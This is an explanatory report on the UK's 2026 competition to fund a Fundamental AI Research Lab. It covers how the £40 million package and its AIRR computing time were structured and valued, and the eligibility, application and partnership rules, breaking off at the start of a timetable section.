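# The UK's 2026 competition to run a £40 million Fundamental AI Research Lab

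## Background: who funds AI research in the UK and why a new lab was planned

The Fundamental AI Research Lab is a publicly funded programme of research into the design of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the way they learn. On 4 March 2026 the UK government invited universities and other research organisations to bid to set up and lead the lab, offering a single winner up to £40 million over six years and free time on national supercomputers. On 23 June the government named two winners: the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), under University College London (UCL), and the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), under the University of Oxford. It also raised the total funding to up to £60 million. According to UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the public body that distributes most government research funding), each lab receives about £8 million at first,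 and the rest depends on an assessment planned for autumn 2026.

### The ministry and the research council

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was the ministry in charge of science and AI policy, announced the lab. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is a public research funder that sits under the ministry but is not a government department. It is made up of seven research councils and two other funding bodies. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the UKRI council that covers computing and mathematics, ran the competition and makes the grants.

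Because of the Haldane principle, a convention that Parliament wrote into the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, British ministries mostly do not choose the winners of research grants themselves. Ministers may set budgets and broad aims, but decisions on individual proposals should follow an expert judgement of their quality, usually by other researchers. DSIT could therefore call for a lab, while EPSRC, which has the panels and rules for this kind of choice, picked who would run it.

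DSIT was still closely involved in the project. When UKRI set out its AI budget in February 2026, the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* noted that part of the money was for work UKRI would deliver on DSIT's behalf. The lab looks like work of that kind. In the UK government's press release of 4 March, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, ministers named one of DSIT's AI ambassadors, Raia Hadsell of Google DeepMind, to chair the judging panel. UKRI's call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, also required the winner to meet EPSRC and DSIT at least monthly until the review.

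UKRI now budgets separately for research that scientists propose and research that serves government priorities. Times Higher Education, in *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*, put funding for scientist-proposed research at £3.653 billion in 2026-27 and broadly flat for four years. Funding for government priorities rises from £1.924 billion to £2.176 billion by 2029-30, or about 13%. The lab has features of both, because the government decided to create it and set its purpose, but EPSRC set no research priorities beyond novel work on fundamental AI and left the agenda to the bidders.

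In July 2026, less than a month after the government named the winners, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT into a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, responded in the society's *Changes to government science department* that science must in no way be a junior partner there. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that the new administration came under pressure in Parliament to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. The merger need not affect money already granted, since the grants come from EPSRC. But the call gave DSIT a place on the lab's advisory board, and EPSRC will have to decide on most of the funding under a ministry that did not launch the scheme.

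### From the Action Plan to the call

The policy behind the lab goes back to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025), which Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Clifford put strong fundamental research first in the list of the country's assets in AI, though the opening recommendations mostly concern computers, data and trained people. He argued that spending was less risky than holding back. Britain would still benefit from the machines and people it paid for if AI progress slowed, but if progress continued and the country had no stake in advanced AI, others would make the important decisions abroad.

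In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), ministers warned that a few companies at the frontier would have outsized global influence, and promised a unit to back British companies. This became the Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million for UK companies. When EPSRC later listed the new lab's aims, the first was to "secure the UK's stake in the next generation of AI systems", which applies much the same idea to universities.

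Clifford's plan also shaped the computing available to the lab. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a set of publicly funded supercomputers that researchers and small companies can use free of charge. Training a large model takes more specialised chips than most university groups can buy, and in *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* the UK government acknowledged an acute shortage of public machines for this work. The largest AIRR machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and started up in July 2025. At the other site, Cambridge, a system called Zenith has replaced Dawn, which Cambridge University Hospitals says had supported more than 350 projects.

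Clifford recommended expanding the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. In an infographic on its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the UK government puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2 exaflops in 2024 and 21 in 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The target for 2030 is 420 exaflops, so the twentyfold rise is measured from 2025, after capacity had already grown tenfold in a year. In a one-year update on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), ministers said they had committed £2 billion to this expansion.

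Clifford also advised that spreading large amounts of computing thinly has little effect. Researchers who are new to the AIRR can apply for up to 10,000 GPU hours, while EPSRC offered the lab millions of GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the chip on which most AI models train.

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026 and presented it as a key part of delivering the Action Plan. It committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, its biggest area of investment for the period. It promised in general terms to "invest at scale" in the mathematics, computer science and engineering beneath new AI systems, and to maintain an environment in which curiosity-driven research thrives. The areas it favoured included explainable AI (systems whose decisions people can follow) and edge computing (running models on local devices instead of in distant data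 centres). UKRI gave no separate figure for fundamental research and left the detail to a delivery plan. Much of the rest of the strategy is about skills, adoption by business, and helping companies grow.

This makes the lab a useful test of how serious the promises were. Thirteen days after the strategy came out, the government described the call as "an early first step" towards delivering it. The funding is modest. Even the enlarged total of £60 million over six years is less than 4% of the strategy's four-year budget of £1.6 billion.

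### What EPSRC already funded

EPSRC had paid for fundamental AI research before. In UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence*, a call with a June 2023 deadline, it offered up to £20 million for up to three research hubs, which would start in February 2024 and run for five years. It excluded bids that only applied current AI methods to a practical area. Its suggested topics included measuring how uncertain a model's answers are and building cause and effect into models.

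The 2026 call repeats some of the earlier wording almost exactly, including the passage on theoretical foundations and methodological barriers. The subject was not new, but the lab was to be larger than the earlier hubs and have a somewhat different aim. Each hub could receive between £6 million and £8 million and could not spend any of it on doctoral students. The lab was to receive several times as much, train at least ten doctoral students, and pursue a single vision that might change the direction of AI model development. EPSRC spoke of building a "critical mass" of researchers, and presumably thought separate hubs of the earlier size would not provide one.

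David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, also directs an existing research hub on generative AI, according to the Gen AI Hub's *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*.

### Fundamental research and frontier labs

Press reports sometimes call the new lab a "frontier AI lab". That phrase usually means a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies train very large models, sell access to them, and put much of their effort into improving the next one. The new lab is meant for fundamental research, which is the search for other ways to design AI systems or get them to learn. This research may produce a theorem, or a small experimental model with no commercial value.

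Companies also do fundamental research. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in most of today's language models. EPSRC therefore asked for research in areas that commercial labs were not pursuing because the work was too early-stage or too risky, and it told bidders not to duplicate what the industrial frontier labs emphasise. Applicants based solely in industry were not eligible.

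On those terms, a plan to build a British rival to ChatGPT would have been a poor bid, and it would also have been unaffordable. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, said in the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* that the country cannot win simply by trying to outspend the largest technology companies on data and computing. The lab may work at the frontier of research, but it is not what the industry calls a frontier lab.

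### The government's case for the lab

In March the UK government based its case for the new lab on three faults of current AI: hallucinations, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning. It did not define these terms, but each has a fairly settled meaning.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as fluently and confidently as a true one. For example, a lawyer who asks for precedents may get a made-up case, complete with parties, court and date. This can happen because language models learn to continue text in likely ways, and a citation can look likely without being real.

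Memory is unreliable because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once and may overlook things even within that limit. Conversations with users also don't normally change what it learned in training. For example, someone who mentions a nut allergy early in a long conversation might later get a recipe for peanut satay sauce.

Reasoning is unpredictable when success on one problem is a poor guide to success on the next. A model might work out a delivery schedule correctly, then get it wrong after someone renames the towns or adds an irrelevant remark about the weather.

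The complaint is that people cannot rely on current systems, though in the same release the government credited AI with helping to screen patients for cancer and design better batteries.

Developers have usually improved AI models by scaling them, which means keeping the basic design but making the model larger and training it on more data with more chips. The government wanted the lab to rethink how people build AI tools "rather than simply scaling up existing systems". EPSRC went further in the call, stating that the necessary advances "will not simply emerge from scaling models". Neither offered evidence for this claim in March, and researchers disagree about it.

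The case does not rest entirely on that claim. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to fix hallucinations, since their customers complain about them. So the gap a public lab could fill is probably in approaches to these faults that are too speculative for a company to back. If such approaches exist, they could be worth some public money as a hedge, even if scaling continues to work. But this meant bidders had to aim at problems that the richest companies in the field are already working on, using approaches those companies have passed over.

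Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also argued that if Britain is the country breaking new ground, "we can make sure our values are baked in from the outset". This seems the weakest part of the case for the lab. A university lab can invent a new design and publish it, and EPSRC wanted the work to be as open as possible, but whoever uses that design to train a large model will decide most of how the model behaves. A stronger national argument is that the lab could help keep skilled researchers in the country, which was also one of EPSRC's aims.

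By June, when the UK government announced the two winners, the emphasis had shifted to AI that would be cheaper to run, work on ordinary hardware and reduce the country's reliance on others. Barber mentioned inaccurate answers, but the other two faults named in March did not come up again.

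## What the winner was offered: money, computing time and students

The £40 million that ministers announced in March was the sum of three grants, and EPSRC promised the winner only two of them: a research grant for the first 18 months and a six-year training grant for doctoral students, together worth about £7.9 million. The third, up to £32 million for five more years of research, depended on a later review. These terms were for a single lab, before the June decision to fund two.

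### How the £40 million adds up

British research councils price projects at full economic cost (FEC), which is everything a project costs the university. This includes the salaries of people hired for the work and a share of the cost of professors' time, the buildings, the library and the payroll office. On research grants, EPSRC pays 80% of the full economic cost and the host covers the other 20%.

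In the call, UKRI capped the full cost of the initial research grant at £7.5 million, of which EPSRC would pay up to £6 million. EPSRC would also pay all of the doctoral training grant, up to £1.9 million.

| Grant | Length | Full cost | EPSRC pays | Host pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial research grant | 18 months | £7.5m | £6.0m | £1.5m |
| Training grant | 6 years | £1.9m | £1.9m | nothing |
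| Second research grant, after the review | 5 years | £40.0m | £32.0m | £8.0m |
| Total | 6 years | £49.4m | £39.9m | £9.5m |

EPSRC's payments come to £39.9 million, or £40 million in round numbers.

The call is confusing on this point because it also describes the second research grant as "up to £40 million at 100% FEC". That figure is the full cost of the second stage, of which EPSRC would pay 80%, or £32 million. Mistaking it for EPSRC's contribution would put the whole package at nearly £48 million. The full cost of this one grant matches what EPSRC would pay on all three only by coincidence. The summary in the UK government's *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)*, a copy of the call on the government's grants website, is clearer. It gives the total as up to £40 million, in stages, for research and training together.

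UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form*, which EPSRC completed before the launch, splits the £40 million into about £38 million for research, funded at 80% of full cost, and £2 million for training, funded at 100%. The full cost of the research would therefore be about £47.5 million, which matches the total of the two research grants in the call.

The host's share is therefore £9.5 million if EPSRC awards everything, nearly a fifth of the true cost of the lab. Some of this isn't new spending, because it covers the lab's share of bills the university already pays, such as professors' salaries and heating. The university still can't use that money for something else. If the lab does well, the host's contribution would rise from about £1 million a year under the initial research grant to £1.6 million a year under the second.

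EPSRC asked for no institutional money beyond this standard 20% and told panels to ignore any extra that a university offered, presumably to stop rich universities from buying an advantage. It did expect the lab to bring in substantial support from companies and other partners over its lifetime, in cash or in kind. For example, a company might endow a professorship or top up an academic's salary. EPSRC named no target for this support, which doesn't count towards the £40 million.

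Under the call's timetable, the initial 18-month research grant would run from May 2026 to the end of October 2027, and the second, five-year grant would start in May 2027. The grants would overlap by six months, so the whole programme would last six years. The lab would start fairly small, with EPSRC's research funding averaging £4 million a year under the initial grant and £6.4 million a year under the second. About 80% of the money would come only if the lab passed the review.

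### The computing time

Besides the money, EPSRC offered 2 million GPU hours a year on the AIRR supercomputers, which makes 12 million over six years. Of these, 3 million were for the first 18 months.

Two million GPU hours is equivalent to about 228 GPUs running continuously for a year. The lab could in principle use the same allowance to run 2,000 GPUs for six weeks instead, if the machine had that many free.

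Two million GPU-hours a year is a lot for a university group. Shared equally among ten doctoral students and six postdoctoral researchers, the smallest team the call allowed, it would give each person about 14 GPUs running around the clock. Each year's allocation is also twice the maximum of 1 million hours that the government's Sovereign AI unit offers a start-up, but it is about 4% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if all its chips ran continuously.

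The lab's computing allowance is tiny by the standards of frontier labs. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a study of the rental market by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes AI companies signing four- and five-year contracts for clusters equivalent to between 24,000 and 48,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, or more. The lab's allowance is less than 1% of the smaller figure, and probably on older chips. With 228 GPUs, a team can test a new design on small and medium-sized models, but somebody with a bigger computer would have to test it at the size of a leading commercial model. This limit matters because the lab is supposed to change the direction of AI development.

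The offer of computing time is also not entirely firm. UKRI calls the 2 million hours a guarantee in one place but says "up to" in another. All use of the AIRR is subject to government priorities, such as responding to a national crisis or making room for large-scale research for public benefit. If these disrupt the lab's plans, it gets advance notice and help with rescheduling. That is reasonable for a public machine, but the lab has only an allowance of hours and no GPUs of its own, so an experiment planned for May might have to wait until July, and a doctoral student could miss a June conference deadline.

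### What the GPU hours are worth

In March the UK government valued the computing time at "tens of millions of pounds", without showing a calculation. The price of renting the same hours is one check on that estimate.

The GPUs in Isambard-AI belong to the same generation as Nvidia's H100, so the H100 is the natural comparison. According to SemiAnalysis, a one-year contract for H100s cost $2.35 per GPU hour in March 2026, the month of the call. Contract prices are a better guide here than the advertised rates for renting by the hour, because most of the market runs on contracts of six months or longer, and a lab that needs a couple of hundred GPUs for years would sign one. Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* converted £40 million to $53.4 million that month, an exchange rate of about $1.335 to the pound.

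At that rate an H100 hour cost about £1.76. The lab's computing time was then worth:

- £3.5 million a year
- £5.3 million for the first 18 months
- £21 million over six years.

So the government's claim is only just true, and only if the lab passes the review and uses its full allowance for six years. At the start, the winner could count on computing time worth about £5 million. This was still valuable, because renting 3 million hours would have used nearly 90% of EPSRC's £6 million for research over the same period.

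SemiAnalysis put the same contract at only $1.70 in October 2025. H100 rents then rose by almost 40% in five months, largely because demand for running AI models and agents outgrew supply. Most observers had expected rents to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

H100 rental prices were higher still by the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October, completed rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. Silicon Data, which tracks computing prices, listed its H100 index at $3.10 in late November on its page for the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. The index has some standing in the market, as the exchange operator CME planned to launch futures on H100 rental prices with Silicon Data in October, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia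 GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*.

The table converts all of these prices at the March exchange rate. They measure slightly different things, so they are best read as a range.

| H100 price per GPU hour | First 3 million hours | All 12 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | £3.8m | £15m |
| $2.35 (one-year contract, March 2026) | £5.3m | £21m |
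| $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | £6.2m | £25m |
| $3.10 (Silicon Data index, November 2026) | £7.0m | £28m |
| $3.53 (advertised rates, October 2026) | £7.9m | £32m |

The value of the computing time depends even more on the type of chip than on the date, and the call did not specify a type. On Silicon Data's November list, an hour on an A100, the generation before the H100, cost $1.64, while an hour on the newer B200 cost $6.94. Twelve million hours would be worth about £15 million on the A100 and £62 million on the B200. If the lab has to use today's machines until 2032, £21 million is probably too high, since the machines will be very old by then. If the government's expansion of the AIRR gives the lab newer chips, the figure could be much too low.

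The rental price also leaves out the value of having access to chips that are hard to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out. A university with £3.5 million a year in cash might have struggled to find 228 GPUs at any sensible price. On balance I think the government's phrase is acceptable, although "about £20 million, if all goes well" would have been more informative.

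### The doctoral students

The training grant had to support at least ten doctoral students for four years each. For 2026-27, UKRI's minimum stipend (the student's living allowance) is £21,805 and the minimum tuition fee is £5,238. At those rates, one student costs £27,043 a year, and ten students cost about £1.08 million over four years.

This leaves about £818,000 of the £1.9 million. The lab could spend up to £350,000 of it on managing the training programme, for example organising group events and courses for the students. If it spent the full £350,000, about £468,000 would remain, or £11,700 per student per year.

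That remainder had to cover each student's research costs, such as travel, materials and summer schools, and any stipend above the minimum. If research costs took £4,000 a year, the lab could raise stipends by £7,700, to about £29,500. That would help a student in London or Oxford considerably, but it would still be far less than a salary at an AI company. EPSRC allowed higher stipends where the bidder could justify them, and suggested that business partners might pay for top-ups. UKRI said in its equality assessment that higher stipends could attract students from lower-income backgrounds.

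Alternatively, the lab could take more students. At the minimum rates, £468,000 would pay for four more, but this would leave less than £36,000 for the research costs of all fourteen over four years. Ten or eleven well-supported students seems more realistic, unless the lab saved on management or found money elsewhere.

Inflation should not much reduce what these sums can buy. UKRI told bidders to cost everything at 2026-27 rates and said it would add an allowance for rising fees and stipends when it finalised the grant.

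EPSRC pays 100% of the training grant, but the host still has some costs. It cannot charge the grant for the time academics spend supervising students. EPSRC also pays fees only up to the rate for home students, and universities normally charge students from abroad much more, so the host has to waive the difference or find the money elsewhere.

Up to half of the students on the grant could come from abroad, a limit EPSRC had raised from 30%. The higher limit fits the aim of attracting talent to Britain, and the lab would probably need it because it had to recruit quickly in a competitive field.

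The students' funding did not depend on the review. This was sensible because studentships could start as late as the 2027-28 academic year. If the lab failed the review and its initial research grant ran out at the end of October 2027, a student who had arrived that month could otherwise have lost their stipend within weeks. Researchers might still leave if the lab failed, so EPSRC asked hosts to show that they had enough supervisors and pastoral support for every student, whether or not the second research grant came through.

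### Limits on spending

Most of the initial research grant was for people. It could pay for postdoctoral researchers, software engineers, data scientists and technical staff, as well as travel, training and exchanges with companies or other universities. EPSRC required the equivalent of at least six full-time postdoctoral researchers, so that they would have time to help train the students as well as do their own work. It also required at least one paid post with responsibility for equality, diversity and inclusion.

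Six is a low minimum for a grant of this size. If we assume, for illustration, that a researcher's full cost is £150,000 a year, £7.5 million would pay for about 33 people for 18 months. A new lab would not have that many people on its first day, so it could find spending the money in time harder than making it last.

EPSRC did not allow transfers between the research grant and the training grant, so the lab could not spend unused research money on an eleventh student or leftover training money on a programmer. The lab's research objectives also had to be achievable without the students. That requirement makes sense because the two grants could end more than four years apart, and it also prevented bidders from treating doctoral students as cheap research staff.

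The strictest rule was that the initial research grant could not pay for any item of equipment worth more than £25,000 including VAT. That limit allows laptops and a decent workstation, but a single server with eight top-end GPUs costs several times as much. The lab could not use this grant to build even a small computing cluster, so it would depend heavily on the AIRR and its queue for large experiments.

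## What bidders had to propose and prove

EPSRC wanted to give the money and computing time to an institution with a long record in AI and a research idea that companies had passed over. It let bidders choose the idea almost freely but was much stricter about who could bid.

### The research idea

EPSRC set no topics because, as UKRI explained in the call, the field is broad and the lab should serve future needs as well as present ones. A bid could propose, for example, a new kind of memory for AI models or a mathematical theory of why training works. But it needed a single vision, so a university with eight good AI groups couldn't just combine eight unrelated projects in one bid. The groups all had to work towards the same change in how people build models.

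The rule against work that commercial labs were already pursuing excluded a larger language model of the usual kind and probably a better coding assistant. The work also had to be early-stage or risky, which excluded some projects that companies ignore for other reasons. A chatbot for Welsh speakers, for example, might interest no frontier lab, but its methods would be familiar and its scientific risk low.

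EPSRC worded this rule in two ways. In most places, including the instructions for the main document, it told bidders to target areas "not currently pursued by commercial AI labs". In one place it asked them only to avoid duplicating the frontier labs' "areas of emphasis". Under the first wording, one small team at one company could disqualify an idea by working on it, and the big companies employ so many researchers that someone there has probably tried most of what a professor would propose. The second wording rules out only the companies' main lines of work.

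Bidders had no way to check the stricter version, because companies don't publish everything they do. Even the published research is hard to keep up with. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 12,026 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. But the papers have become more open. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and data rose from 11% to 64%.

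Companies seem to have become more secretive over part of the same period. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report in which seven current and former scientists said Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. In the same excerpt, one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. If the embargo still applied in March 2026, a bidder might not have known about a strategic result DeepMind had reached the previous autumn.

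The broader figures point the same way but are weaker evidence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows the share of AI papers with industry funding rising from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then falling 14% in relative terms, to roughly 10%. The share could easily fall without any new secrecy if universities were publishing more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose, shows the average dropping from 58 to 40 in a year. But the 2025 index added new questions and companies, and it measures disclosure about finished models rather than research in progress.

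In practice, the panel could only judge whether companies were likely to be working on an idea. Its chair, Raia Hadsell, knew a lot about Google DeepMind's plans but presumably couldn't share them with bidders. A convincing bid would explain why companies would stay away, for example because any payoff was ten years off or because rivals could copy the result for free. The panel can't have applied the rule to whole subjects, since UKRI lists robots among BOLD's research areas and many companies work on AI for robots.

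The rule also applied only to what companies were doing at the time. If the lab shows that a neglected approach works, companies with far more computing power can adopt it within months. The lab would then have succeeded in changing the direction of AI, but not necessarily in securing Britain's stake in it.

### Who could bid

EPSRC first told applicants they had to be a university, then changed this to "research organisation" on 5 March, the day after the government announced the lab. UKRI's standard rules, set out in *Organisational eligibility*, allow applications from universities, independent research organisations, public sector research establishments, UKRI's own institutes, NHS bodies and Catapults, which are publicly backed technology centres. These organisations must normally be based and owned in the UK and run on a not-for-profit basis.

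On paper, many organisations could lead a bid, including the independent research organisations approved by UKRI. Among these are the Alan Turing Institute, which is the national institute for AI, the Royal Shakespeare Company and the National Trust. Each team also needed an organisation with the power to award degrees, since the lab would train doctoral students. The Turing Institute, for instance, could have led a bid only with a university on the team.

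The evidence EPSRC required of a lead organisation narrowed the field far more. It had to show:

- a considerable record of world-leading work in fundamental AI, judged by its results
- a research environment in which it could set up and run a large lab quickly
- a defined AI strategy
- a supportive setting for training students
- an ability to win partnerships or money from industry.

Probably only a small number of British institutions could show all of this, and EPSRC advised the rest not to apply. The requirements suited a lab that had to start within weeks, but were less suited to finding neglected ideas, because a small group with a strange but promising proposal would have had to persuade a larger university to lead it. EPSRC also refused projects that the applicants had already submitted to UKRI or any other funder, unless it had invited them to resubmit.

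EPSRC also excluded individuals based solely in industry. However, UKRI's *Individual eligibility* allows people with an honorary post at an eligible organisation to apply, provided that their link to it is formal and lasting and they can carry out research there as if they were employees. A company scientist with an honorary chair at UCL might therefore have qualified as a co-lead.

Scientists abroad could be co-leads only under UKRI's agreements with the Research Council of Norway and with IIASA, a research institute in Austria. The lab was meant to attract leading researchers from around the world, but it would generally have to hire those based abroad after the award.

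EPSRC allowed each organisation to lead only one bid and each researcher to appear on only one, but it didn't limit how many bids a university could join through different members of staff. UKRI's *Roles in funding applications* classes any institution where a project co-lead works as a "collaborating organisation", a separate status from lead organisation. A university could therefore lead one bid while other professors on its staff joined a rival bid.

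This happened with both winners, as UCL also takes part in BOLD and Oxford in SOFAIR. The limit on researchers stopped two bids from claiming the same famous professor, but a large university could still have two chances of a share in what was meant to be a single award.

The rule was easy to misread. At the University of Cambridge, C2D3's *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call* told staff that EPSRC permitted only one application per institution, and asked anyone interested to contact ai@cam, which was coordinating it. Taken literally, the notice might have discouraged people from joining another university's bid, though Cambridge is now a member of SOFAIR.

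The call described the competition as open to consortia, but on 13 March EPSRC added that bids from single institutions were welcome. Bidders had to name their planned partners in a compulsory survey, and EPSRC also clarified that these names were not binding. The winner could add other institutions later.

### The application

The main document, on vision and approach, could fill only four pages. The other parts had word limits.

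| Document | Limit | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 550 words | The project in plain English |
| Vision and approach | 4 pages, plus 1 for a workplan diagram | The research and how the lab would do it |
| Team | 2,000 words | Why these people could lead the lab |
| Host's support | 1,000 words | What the institution would do for the lab |
| Training environment | 1,000 words | Why the lab should train doctoral students, and how |
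| Co-creation and stakeholders | 1,000 words | How the lab would work with others |
| Resources and costs | 1,000 words | Why the larger costs were necessary |
| Ethics and responsible research | 500 words | Possible harms and how to manage them |
| Doctoral students | 500 words, plus a costing template | How the lab would use the training grant |

The four pages describing the research and the plan for carrying it out would hold perhaps 2,500 words in 11-point Arial. That is only a quarter of the whole application, which would run to about 10,000 words. But the vision and the team counted most in the judging.

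The first half of the four-page document had to explain why the research was important, what new knowledge it might produce and why it should be done now. Assessors also looked for the independent agenda described above and a way to turn discoveries into something people could use, where possible by releasing them as open source.

The other half was about delivery. Bidders had to set out how they would bring institutions together in the first six months, run the 18-month grant and use the AIRR supercomputers. They also had to show that they could recruit and keep staff, spend the money on time and manage risks. If they gave delivery two pages, they had two left for the science of a six-year programme. That is enough space to explain an idea clearly, but hardly enough to include the early experiments or mathematics that might show whether a risky idea was sound. Bidders could not use links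 to add this material, because EPSRC allowed links only for references and did not require assessors to open them.

For the team section, EPSRC used a narrative CV, which replaces the usual list of papers and grants with an account of what people have contributed. Under UKRI's *Résumé for Research and Innovation (R4RI)*, a team submits one such account, even if its members work at different institutions. The account had four headings: new ideas and tools, the development of other people, service to the research community, and benefits to wider society. Of the section's 2,000 words, 1,500 were for this account, or about 150 per person in a team of ten, and 500 were for context such as career breaks.

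Assessors wanted evidence that bidding teams had done world-leading work in fundamental AI and had set up and managed large, complex programmes. A brilliant theorist who had never run a large programme would have needed an experienced manager on the team.

The vice-chancellor or someone of similar rank had to approve the host's statement. EPSRC wanted to know how the institution would protect staff time for the lab, recruit quickly enough for a short first grant and help the lab continue after public funding ended. Assessors could give credit for practical help such as space or equipment, but had to ignore any extra cash. The distinction may have been hard to apply, since refurbishing a floor for the lab also costs a university money.

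In the training section, bidders had to explain what doctoral students would gain from the lab that they could not get from an ordinary studentship. Each student needed a distinct research question, and the students would do part of their training together. A separate section covered what the lab would spend on the students. Bidders entered their figures in a template and had to explain any choice that UKRI hadn't fixed.

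In the section on co-creation, bidders described how researchers, outside organisations, EPSRC and DSIT would develop the lab together. EPSRC expected bidders to involve people in all parts of the UK, which could have been a weak point for a team drawn entirely from London and Oxford. In the section on costs, assessors wanted bidders to justify the larger items, particularly staff, but did not want a line-by-line budget.

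The ethics section, limited to 500 words, asked about possible misuse and accidental harm, how the lab would increase the benefits of its work, and how it would handle privacy and consent if it collected data. Applicants who saw no ethical issues could say so and explain why. Five hundred words is very little for a lab that hopes to change how people build AI. EPSRC defended the limit in the equality assessment that UKRI published, saying it would examine responsible research in more depth at the later review, but by then it would already have chosen the research.

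### How the lab should work

EPSRC suggested that the lab could be a physical or virtual centre based around the lead organisation, with researchers and students spread across several institutions if that made sense. This arrangement is quite practical for a field in which most experiments run on remote computers, although people in different cities may find it harder to build the critical mass that EPSRC wanted.

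The competition guidance suggested an academic director with a strong record in fundamental AI and in managing large groups. A training lead would look after the doctoral programme, and a wider leadership team would represent the lab's different disciplines and career stages. A small management group beneath them would include a lab manager and people responsible for technology, finance, evaluation and equality. Bidders could propose another arrangement, but the paid equality post and an independent advisory board were compulsory.

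The advisory board had to meet every quarter and include people from industry, universities and DSIT, the sponsoring ministry. The lab would choose its own research agenda, but EPSRC, its funder, required a seat on the leadership board and would therefore be present when the lab made decisions.

EPSRC asked bidders to commit to making data, code and the details of how systems work "as open as possible". It also wanted the lab to help industry adopt its discoveries. When UKRI announced the winners in June, it said both labs would give targeted support to spin-outs, companies that university researchers set up to sell what they have developed.

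Openness and spin-outs can conflict. Investors in a new company usually want it to own something that competitors can't use, while open-source code is available to everyone, including the large American companies that ministers want Britain to rely on less. A lab can do both, for example by publishing a new training method and letting a spin-out sell software built on it. But somebody will have to decide case by case what to release, and EPSRC's phrase is open to interpretation.

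To protect national security, UKRI's "trusted research" policy requires the organisations it funds to check the risks of working with foreign partners. EPSRC also expected the lab to speak to regulators if its work raised concerns under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers intervene when someone acquires sensitive technology or the businesses that own it.

The lab also had to consider bias, privacy, security and ethics where appropriate, and reduce the environmental impact of its work. It had to identify barriers to equality in its own institutions and produce an adequately funded strategy to remove them. These duties are fairly general. EPSRC did not, for example, require a safety assessment before the lab released a model, or name any kind of system it should not build.

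### Why outside partners had to wait

Although EPSRC wanted industry to support the lab later, it did not let bidders include project partners in the application. UKRI defines a project partner as an outside person or organisation that contributes money or help and generally receives nothing from the grant beyond minor costs such as travel. Universities whose staff were co-leads did not count as project partners, so a bid could still include several universities. The ban mainly affected companies, charities and foreign institutions.

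EPSRC gave bidders contradictory guidance on foreign institutions. It told them in one passage to list most international collaborators as project partners, but said in another that project partners were not permitted. A bidder who wanted to work with a foreign laboratory could presumably only mention it in the text of the bid.

UKRI left partners out of the first application mainly to save time. Normally each partner must provide a signed letter on headed paper. According to EPSRC's *Project partners letter of support*, the letter should describe the collaboration in detail and put a value on contributions such as staff time, data and software. The competition was open for about four weeks, and a large company's lawyers could easily spend longer than that on the letter. UKRI explained in the equality assessment that EPSRC would deliberately assess the vision and the ability to lead a large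 programme first, then look at partnerships in more depth at the review. This made the first application simpler for bidders, assessors and UKRI's own staff.

The arrangement had other advantages, whether or not EPSRC intended them. Bidders already backed by a rich company could not use its signed promises to beat a better idea. The winner could settle its research agenda before companies offered money and asked for changes. The panel, chaired by a Google DeepMind executive, did not have to assess formal pledges from Google or its competitors.

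EPSRC wanted proof that bidders could attract industrial support, and let them describe existing relationships. But without signed letters, the panel could not easily tell a firm commitment from informal contact.

Companies also have no obvious reason to pay for research in areas they have chosen not to pursue, though some might see it as a cheap way to keep an eye on an idea that could become important, or to meet doctoral students they would like to hire. Businesses outside the frontier labs may have stronger reasons. A maker of medical devices, for instance, could want AI that runs inside its own machines, even if the companies selling access to giant models have little interest in building it. Besides money, EPSRC suggested that companies could share products and infrastructure, and that staff might move between the companies and the lab. Partners might want rights over the results in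 return, and under UKRI's rules they would have to negotiate those with the lab.

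## From launch to interview: the timetable and how bids were judged

EPSRC gave bidders 29 days to apply. The competition opened on Monday 2 March 2026, two days before ministers announced it, and closed on Tuesday 31 March. EPSRC planned to interview bidders in mid-April and start the lab's grants on 1 May, just over eight weeks after the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
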